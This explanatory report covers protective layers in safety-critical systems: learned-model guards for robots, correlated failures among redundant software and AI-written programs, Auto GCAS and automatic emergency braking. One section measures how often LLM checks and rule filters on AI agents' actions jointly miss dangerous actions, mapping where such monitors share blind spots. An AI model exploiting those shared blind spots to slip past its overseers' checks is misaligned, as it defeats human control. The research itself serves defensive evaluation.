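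Each of the 3,000 trials ran twice, with and without the guard, from the same start and random seed. The two runs were identical until the guard intervened, so the guard caused any difference in outcome.

The guard raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It rescued 369 runs that would have failed and broke 102 that would have succeeded, a net gain of 267. The monitor itself was good, stepping in on 94% of the runs that were going to fail (roughly 770) and 16% of those that were going to succeed (roughly 350). Once the guard had stepped in, it rescued just under half of the failing runs and ruined about three in ten of the good ones.

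In simplex, switching to the backup unnecessarily wastes time but does no harm, because engineers have shown that the backup is safe. A backup that plans with a learned world model has not been shown to be safe, so switching to it after a false alarm can ruin a run that was going well. When the task was to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the model predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that failed in the simulator, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. On that task, the guard rescued 9 runs and ruined 12.

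Planning makes the problem worse. A planner that searches hundreds of options for the best score tends to find options that score well only because the model is wrong about them. The guard did far better where the model was accurate. On the middle-drawer task, it rescued 86 runs that would have failed and caused 5 to fail that would have succeeded.

The guard is worthwhile only if the primary system fails often enough. Over the whole experiment, it rescued 45% of the runs that would have failed and broke 4.7% of those that would have succeeded. If those rates stayed fixed, it would break more runs than it rescued for any primary system that fails less than about 9% of the time. At π0.5's normal failure rate of 2%, it would rescue 9 runs in a thousand and break 46.

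The rates of rescue and breakage can change. When the task was turning on a stove, π0.5 still succeeded 98% of the time, and the monitor stepped in on only 5 of 300 runs, rescuing one and breaking none. That is encouraging, but five interventions are very few to judge from. A self-driving car also needs a much higher ratio of rescue rate to breakage rate. If it completes 9,999 of every 10,000 trips safely, even a monitor that rescues every bad trip has to ruin fewer than about one good trip in 10,000 to be worth having. This calculation counts a rescue and a breakage equally, which is fair for kitchen chores. On a road, preventing a collision could justify many interrupted trips, provided the interruptions didn't end in collisions themselves.

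Some of the alternatives that Crosby and colleagues tried were much worse. They adapted LatentSafe to the same purpose, but on the wine-rack task it prevented 7 failures and caused 80, which cut the success rate from 53% to 29%. They also tried keeping the planner but replacing the monitor's estimate of progress with a different learned one. Across four tasks, this version prevented 152 failures and caused 120. It raised the success rate from 65.2% to 67.8%, while the original reached 80.9%. Crosby and colleagues think that such an estimate can still detect failures well but gives the planner poor guidance.

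Another experiment tested the guard on a real robot arm that had to open a lunchbox with a cloth lid. The arm succeeded in 40% of 120 runs without the guard and 60% of 50 runs with it. With so few runs, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points. The runs were not paired, so it is impossible to count how many the guard turned from success into failure. All 16 guarded runs without an alarm succeeded, as did 14 of the 34 with one. All 20 failures in the guarded runs therefore came after an alarm, so the weak point was the guard's response to alarms.

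### Protecting the monitor from the network's software

A guard also has to run on time, as the drone crashes in the *SOTER* simulation showed. Neural networks make delays more likely because they usually run on large operating systems with unpredictable timing. These systems also have many openings for an attacker.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, divide one small computer in two. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, gives each half its own processor cores and memory. One half runs Linux and the neural controller, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. The other half runs the monitor and the backup, and only this half can command the motors. The monitor can still act if the network crashes or an attacker takes over Linux.

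Nesti and colleagues first tried the design on a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the pole was still within the region from which a conventional backup controller could recover it, and whether the network's commands were arriving on time. After a hard push, the network began to lose control and the backup restored the balance. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Strictly, the monitor should also predict one step ahead, but they left this out to save computing time. They report that the omission never mattered in their experiments.

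The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its monitor used only distances from a laser scanner, not camera images. As obstacles got closer, the backup limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits took effect near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

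This kind of separation does not correct a wrong domain model. Nesti and colleagues set the stopping distances by experiment, because the rover's wheels slid on that floor. On a more slippery floor the distances could be too short, and the protected half of the computer would still apply them. They also kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have repeatedly stopped the rover needlessly in a corridor about two metres wide.

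The paper describes demonstrations and gives no failure rates over repeated trials. Neither machine has a learned world model, since the networks turn readings directly into commands. Three of the seven co-authors have shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. The paper's principle is sound, but it would be hard to apply to the guards described above because they need much more memory. The networks that measure uncertainty in UNISafe take up 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the protected half of the pendulum's computer had 256 megabytes of ordinary memory, for a monitor that evaluates a single formula.

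### How typical these trials are

The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 163 works on the safety of world models and sorts the evidence by how much it shows. A study may show only that predictions improved, that plans improved, or that the machine behaved more safely when it carried out its plans. The furthest level is sustained operation, with measurements of how quickly faults are detected, how often the guard intervenes and whether an update makes things worse.

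The robot trials reach the third level and partly reach the fourth, because they test monitors and interventions in operation. This makes them more informative than much of the field. Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace the whole path from a wrong prediction to its consequence, as Cao and Bansal do in their slippery-car experiment. The survey also compares eight representative defences and gives a limitation of each. For example, one has only simulated results, and another detects anomalies without showing that the machine can recover from them.

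Wang and colleagues want researchers to report violations, task success and the share of rejected plans together, so that a guard can't look safe by stopping everything. They also recommend comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar scenes with its uncertainty just before a violation. UNISafe's uncertainty was too high when the arm stalled and too low before the crash on the slippery patch. Crosby and colleagues' paired counts are the clearest evidence in these trials of the consequences of a guard's mistakes.

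### Rare events and open environments

Even the larger trials are small by the standards of safety engineering. UNISafe let the Jenga tower fall in 4 of 50 replays, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% to 19%. If the tower had never fallen, the rate could still be as high as 6%. Running 3,000 trials without a failure, the size of Crosby and colleagues' experiment, would support a claim of about one failure in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million, the level Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for an assured component, would take about three million trials without a failure.

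More trials of the same sort wouldn't settle the matter, because the experimenters choose what will be unfamiliar. Crosby and colleagues trained their guard on the same range of starting positions that they later used to test it. The test positions were hard for π0.5 but similar to ones in the guard's training. They then widened the ranges by half, one at a time, on four tasks. The guard still helped in seven of eight conditions, and with the more awkward arm poses it raised average success from 44.5% to 62.5%. But these tests still changed only where things start, so they don't show what the guard would do if a person reached across the table.

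UNISafe's design assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears during the run. Researchers can arrange these conditions in a laboratory but not on a public road. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a finite benchmark test without collisions does not prove that the model represents every relevant hazard.

Stopping is also safe for a robot arm bolted to a table, so a run in which it stalls counts only as unfinished. Stalling in a car on a motorway would sometimes lead to an accident.

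## Whether layers fail together

Showing that a guard fails less than once in a million demands takes about three million runs without a failure. Using two guards seems to reduce that to 6,000. Each guard would need to pass 3,000 runs, enough to show that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. If a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, the two should then fail together less than once in a million demands.

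Defence in depth depends on that condition. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, first in programs that different people wrote for the same job, and more recently in AI systems that write programs or check each other's work. The condition usually did not hold, but how far it fell short varied widely.

### How process engineers count layers

A layer's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Engineers in chemical plants use these probabilities in a method called layers of protection analysis. They pick one way an accident could start, estimate how often that happens, and multiply by the failure probability of each layer that could stop the accident. Suppose a vessel loses its cooling once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm on 1 occasion in 10, the automatic shutdown fails on 1 in 100, and the relief valve fails on 1 in 100.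 By this calculation, the vessel should burst about once in a million years.

In a 2001 handbook, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out the method's strict rules for what counts as a layer. A layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must work whatever started the trouble and whether or not the other layers have failed, and someone must be able to check that it performs as claimed. If the alarm and the shutdown read the same temperature sensor, the engineers may count only one of them, or neither if a fault in that sensor started the trouble.

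Under these rules, a guard that uses the primary system's local model does not count as a layer when that model has missed a pedestrian. An emergency brake with its own radar does count in that case, but it does not count on ice if it assumes the same dry-road braking rate as the primary system. A layer's failure probability therefore always applies to a particular kind of accident.

### What a shared cause costs

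Layers can fail from a common cause, such as the flood at Fukushima, even if they share no parts. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

The beta factor is a common way to allow for shared failures. It is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layers. For example, if two layers each fail on 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, that cause alone defeats both layers on 1 demand in 1,000. Including separate failures that coincide, both layers fail on about 1 demand in 900.

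A third layer of the same kind would hardly help. The chance of all layers failing together would fall from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000, whereas with three independent layers it would be 1 in a million. Making both of the original layers ten times more reliable would reduce the chance to about 1 in 9,900 if a tenth of their failures were still shared, which is a tenfold improvement instead of the hundredfold one expected from independent layers. Keeping their original reliability but cutting the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about 1 in 5,000.

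The beta factor is easy to use, but someone has to supply its value. It also doesn't explain why layers that share no parts would fail together.

### Situations that are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written independently by different people to the same specification can fail together even if they share no parts. They defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. The same idea extends to any protective layer and any situation it might face.

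Suppose a situation has difficulty θ, so that a layer picked at random fails in it with probability θ. Two layers developed separately then both fail with probability θ². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all situations, and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

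Engineers get the first term by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so in this model multiplying the failure rates never overstates the risk. It gives the exact risk only if every situation is equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

Assuming that layers fail independently causes only a small error when difficulty varies little. In one example, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

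A few very difficult situations can make joint failures much more common than they would be if the layers failed independently. Suppose each layer misses 90% of the hardest 1% of situations and 0.1% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 10,000 situations. But both fail in 81% of the hardest situations, which raises the overall rate to about 1 in 123. That is about 81 times the independent estimate, and the second layer prevents less than a fifth of the accidents that the first would have let through.

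This happens because the first layer fails mostly in hard situations, where the second layer is also likely to fail. In the example, 90% of the first layer's failures occur in the hardest 1% of situations, and the second layer fails in 90% of those situations. A test of the second layer alone, on ordinary driving, would measure a failure rate of 1%. When the first layer had failed and the car depended on the second, the rate would be 81%.

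Shared training data had a similar effect in the slippery-patch simulation, where the guard's networks all agreed on the wrong speed.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how majority voting, where the system uses the answer most of its programs give, performs when some inputs are harder than others. In their hypothetical example, all programs get the same 99% or so of inputs right, but a tenth of them fail on the hardest inputs. The average program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs cuts that failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, it would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with 5 if they failed independently.

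Voting can make failures more likely. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding more programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. This can't happen where any one layer is enough to stop the accident, though each extra layer adds false alarms. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their figures for how difficult inputs are, because in 1985 hardly anyone had measured this.

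### Layers with different weaknesses

The 1985 model draws both layers from the same population, so the same situations are hard for both. If the layers work in different ways, each has its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the more general formula, for a system that builds software and another that checks it:

joint failure = (average for the first) × (average for the second) + covariance

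The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those situations tend to be easy for the other layer, and then the two fail together less often than independent layers would. Ghanem credits this result to Littlewood and Miller, who published it in 1989 after asking what happens when a project forces its teams to use different methods.

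Suppose one of the car's layers uses a camera and another uses radar. Each still misses 90% of its own hardest 1% of situations and 0.1% of the rest, but the two sets of hard situations don't overlap. Perhaps the camera fails mainly in fog and the radar mainly near large metal structures. The layers now fail together about once in 53,000 situations, about five times less often than they would if their failures were independent.

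The benefit disappears quickly if some situations are hard for both layers. If a tenth of each layer's hardest situations are also hard for the other, the layers fail together about once in 1,200 situations, eight times as often as if they failed independently. Heavy rain at night might be enough to cause that much overlap. Designers who want to use Littlewood and Miller's result therefore have to show that almost no situations are hard for both layers, not just that the layers are different.

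Ghanem proposes a way to measure the overlap. Engineers plant known flaws unrelated to the builder and record the share the checker misses, then do the same with the builder's own flaws. The measure is the second miss rate divided by the first, so a checker that misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the builder's has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the pair does better than independent layers would.

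### A layer simple enough to have no faults

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate for one kind of pair. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel that certainly contains faults, paired with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. It starts with the case where either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state.

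Suppose the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the simple one has no faults. A simple channel without faults never fails, so the pair can fail only if the engineers are wrong, which has a 1 in 100 chance. At worst, a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does, so the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, describe this product as a conservative bound on the chance that the system fails.

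Difficult conditions don't invalidate this calculation, because the second number is the probability that the simple channel contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. A foggy night can make the complex channel fail without changing whether the simple channel had a fault from the start.

The bound assumes that engineers know both numbers, but in practice they estimate them, and one mistaken belief about the road could make both estimates too optimistic. For this calculation, "no faults" means that the channel never fails on any demand it will meet, so an emergency brake that wrongly assumes a dry road has a fault even if its code is flawless. A proof about the code therefore can't justify 99% confidence unless the engineers are equally confident in the braking rate.

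Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to guards with no learned parts, some of which they think could be "possibly perfect". The guard that keeps a drone inside its airspace is a good candidate. But nobody could seriously claim even a small chance that a learned pedestrian detector never makes a mistake. If that chance is zero, the bound is the failure rate of the complex channel, and adding the detector doesn't lower it.

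### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Several projects were then using or planning N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310's flap control system, for example, ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Such comparisons catch an error only if the programs don't both make it.

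Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a trusted reference program. They estimated that a million tests would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

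Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which the pair wrote a few years later, adds that many of the joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee's model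 would predict this, because it only requires that the same inputs be hard for the programs to handle correctly.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, the average program failed on 7 tests in 10,000, and the average group of three failed on 4 in 100,000, about 17 times fewer. The published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 1 test in a million.

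### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the study's programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted their results had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left its programmers less room to write different programs.

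The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's side came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs, using a method close to UCLA's. The project led to the paper *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, its team, which included their critic John Kelly, reached the same conclusion about independence as they had. Another critic, Michael Lyu, remained less convinced. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which he wrote years later with Cai and Vouk, still calls fault correlation a debatable topic.

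Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence, even allowing for bias in this account, which is largely their own. They had claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and that nobody should assume it when calculating the reliability of a critical system. Their critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but at the time nobody had compared two processes in a controlled experiment.

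### The same job for AI programmers

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models from several developers and having each write in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million more tests.

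Most of the programs were again excellent, and 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times the expected number.

Most of the joint failures came from one geometry calculation. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be far larger than the second.

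Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests in a million and a group of three failed on 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program falls to about 173. Voting did little to correct the circle mistake, because often two of the three programs had made it. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one test in a million. The figures therefore support a weaker conclusion than that of Ron and colleagues, who take them as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with AI agents is useful.

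Voting reduced failures about threefold here, but 17-fold for the students' programs. The comparison is rough because a few unusual programs can change either figure a lot, but it doesn't suggest that AI programmers are more varied than human ones.

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) used twelve language models on 224 programming problems of many kinds. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independence would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%, so the two extra programs brought the groups little closer to independence.

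### AI checks on AI actions

The measurements closest to defence in depth for AI concern agents that use software tools. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database in one step, so developers add checks that run before a proposed action is executed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often such checks miss the same dangerous action.

One of the five checks was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models, GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, which read the action and gave a verdict. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

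The rules missed 13.4% of these 560 actions, and one of the language models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time. This happened 1.3% of the time, or for 7 actions. Two language models that each missed 10.5% would both have missed the same action 1.1% of the time if their misses were independent, but this happened 5.2% of the time, or for 29 actions.

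Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. Two layers that each miss 10% of cases are worth two if 1% of cases get past both, but only one if 10% do. The joint miss rate equals the typical miss rate of a single layer raised to the power of this number. Unlike the figures above, the table counts a referral to a human reviewer as a miss.

| Checks in use | Dangerous actions that all of them missed, out of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
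|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 35 to 53 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and one Claude model | 27 to 32 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Three Claude models | 32 | 1.5 |
| All four language models | 19 | 1.7 |
| Rules and one language model | 7 to 14 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rules and all four language models | 2 | 2.8 |

One language model combined with a list of rules worked better than four language models. The typical correlation between two checks' misses was 0.43 for two language models and 0.01 for the rules and a language model, where 0 means no association and 1 means that both checks miss exactly the same actions.

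Yang does not claim that the rules and the models are independent. He planned a formal test of whether any association was small enough to ignore, but it had too few joint misses to be conclusive. The rules, models and actions also all came through his own project. When he tried actions from another team, every check missed most of them, and the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

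He also tried to find out why the language models miss the same actions. Some actions are harder to judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and he measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other checks got it wrong. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on which checks he used and how he counted referrals. The rest might come from something the models share or from difficulty that this measure doesn't capture, and he can't separate the two with his data.

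Other recent studies have also found that language models make many of the same mistakes. Yang cites Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), who studied a seven-layer defence around a single model and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of layers they could measure. He also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues found that when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is equivalent to about two independent votes.

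Ghanem reports a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, newer models would make better individual layers, but combining them would add less protection than one would expect from their separate scores.

### Which kinds of diversity helped

Keeping the developers apart helped least. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the two groups of students were at universities on opposite sides of the United States, yet every kind of shared fault found in the first analysis appeared in programs from both. Experience made no obvious difference either. The student with the most experience in real-time systems, including work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

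Using a different programming language or agent system made programs a little less likely to fail together. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs that had failed at least once. Among pairs written by the same agent system, 65% failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs written by different systems and 55% of pairs written in different languages.

Mixing models helped more in Campos's study, where groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the ideal improvement. In Yang's study, adding a model from another company, DeepSeek, brought almost no benefit. Its misses overlapped with those of the other models about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

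Shared training data is a likely reason for layers to fail together. Ghanem points out that models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code. Standards for independent verification require separate staff, management and budgets, which made sense when people did the checking. But two companies can now meet all these requirements and still rely on the same AI model.

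A different kind of mechanism helped most, as with Yang's rules. But a layer also has to detect dangerous actions reliably. The rules missed only about 6% of dangerous actions in two of his collections, one of which was used to tune them. In a third, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 53%. Even if a layer like that fails independently of the others, it lets through about half of what they miss.

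A layer can score better on its own without improving the stack. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate for dangerous actions by a fifth. He then checked every combination of three language models, and the new rules caught nothing that any of them had let through. He recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack.

None of these experiments involved a car or a robot. If the pattern carries over to them, a second camera network would add little protection to the first, even if another company had trained it, but a sensor that works on a different physical principle would add more. On ice, a system that tests the road's grip would add still more, because a better object detector can't help there.

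Checking how well a second guard catches the first guard's failures can take as many runs as testing the pair directly. Suppose the first guard fails once in 1,000 runs. To show that the second catches 99% of those failures, engineers need about 300 of them, with the second guard catching every one, and collecting them takes about 300,000 runs. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100,000 runs also takes about 300,000 runs, all without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise describe checking for independence as a variant of trying to establish safety by testing. They still think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can spot signs that it is missing. Staging hard situations would produce failures faster, but only in situations the engineers had thought of.

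## What operating records show

Protective layers in daily use encounter situations that no engineer thought to test. Two of them have substantial operating records: a system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, and automatic emergency braking in cars. In both cases the primary system is a human, which matters when engineers apply these records to AI.

### Pulling up at the last moment

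In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona turned his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity and passed out. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe the instructor radioing the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

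Auto GCAS works like simplex, with the pilot as the primary system. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, developed it with Lockheed Martin and says it relies on GPS and a stored terrain map. The software uses the aircraft's position and known performance to predict its path, then compares that path with the ground ahead. If it predicts a collision, it always commands the same manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes this as a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

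The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses roughly 300 metres (1,000 feet) during a 5 g pull-up, and about 150 metres more for each second it spends rolling level first. If the system acted three seconds earlier than it had to, it would take the controls more than 400 metres higher and interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway. Waiting is its main protection against nuisance activations, which would spoil exercises and make pilots distrust it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works, because Lockheed Martin and AFRL report the number of saves without the number of nuisance activations.

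The Arizona incident was the fourth confirmed save, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). By August 2020, the system had saved nine aircraft and ten pilots, according to a sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020). Two undated pages give higher totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin also mentions a fleet of more than 600 F-16s, as of about 2019, but gives no flying hours.

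*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. But a count of saves cannot give a failure rate, because it leaves out any crash that the system should have prevented and didn't. Even if Auto GCAS had worked on all 12 known occasions and never failed, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Supporting the 98% figure would take about 150 saves in a row, so the figure must rest mainly on other evidence, presumably simulation and flight tests.

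Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy world to model, because terrain doesn't move and engineers can measure an aircraft's performance in advance. But its terrain map doesn't include other aircraft, so the developers built a separate system to avoid them.

### Braking behind a human driver

A car's automatic emergency brake has to detect obstacles as the car moves. The largest record of how well it works is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these with police reports of crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023.

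The analysts didn't know how far each vehicle had travelled, so they measured exposure by how often other vehicles had hit it from behind, which a car's own emergency brake shouldn't affect much. If cars without the brake run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the brake has cut these crashes by 49%. The analysts then adjusted for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles.

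| Type of crash | Crashes by equipped vehicles | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all | 115,223 | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, moderate injury or worse | 8,375 | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, serious injury or death | 1,064 | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 4,173 | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
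| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious injury or death | 1,268 | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

Automatic brakes roughly halve the most common kind of rear-end crash, and the reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. This is a large benefit, but the brake is a weak protective layer because it fails to prevent about half of the rear-end crashes that the driver has failed to prevent. By comparison, the least reliable of the EPR reactor's three systems has a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10.

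A test track shows how the brake performs in situations that the testers chose. PARTS's figures at least measure the right thing, which is how it performs when the first layer has already failed. Some of those situations are hard for both layers. The brake was less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. It was also less effective at preventing deaths and serious injuries than moderate injuries, and PARTS suggests that the worst crashes may involve speeds and impaired drivers that the brakes weren't designed for.

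For pedestrians and cyclists, more than nine in ten of the crashes still happened. Not all of these were detection failures. If someone steps out closer than the car's stopping distance, the car is no longer in a recoverable state, even with perfect perception. PARTS can't separate these cases from those in which the braking system failed to detect a person in plain view. It also didn't study sideways collisions at junctions, where the American Automobile Association's tests mentioned earlier found no benefit.

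The PARTS data showed whether a vehicle had left the factory with the brake, but not whether the brake was on at the time of the crash. (It was off in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.) So the brakes may do better than 49% when they are switched on. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the carmakers receive only anonymous, combined results, so the average could include both a very good system and a nearly useless one.

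### Braking for nothing

Unwanted braking is much harder to measure because it rarely leads to a police report, and it could also distort PARTS's estimate. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. PARTS would count that crash as a sign of exposure instead of harm caused by the brakes, which would make the brakes look more effective than they are. The effect is probably small. If the brakes caused cars to be hit from behind 5% more often, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS also cites mileage-based studies that support its choice of measure.

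Most of the public evidence comes from complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 owner reports about Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. The drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead, so the fault was not necessarily in the emergency brake. NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer. A second investigation, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), concerned emergency brakes and drew on 69 reports.

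Neither number is a rate, because many drivers who experience a false alarm never report it and nobody knows how many times the same cars braked correctly. Engineers who wanted to use such a brake as the backup in a self-driving car would need to know both the total number of false alarms and the number of times the brake worked correctly.

### The American rule

Nearly all new American cars have automatic braking because 20 carmakers pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles of all weights up to 10,000 pounds. The IIHS, which is funded by insurers, helped broker the pledge. The pledge set a low standard, and many current brakes do much better than it required. A brake could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25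 mph.

NHTSA adopted a far stricter rule in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The difficulty increases faster than the speed. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph, so its sensors must reliably detect an obstacle six times as far away.

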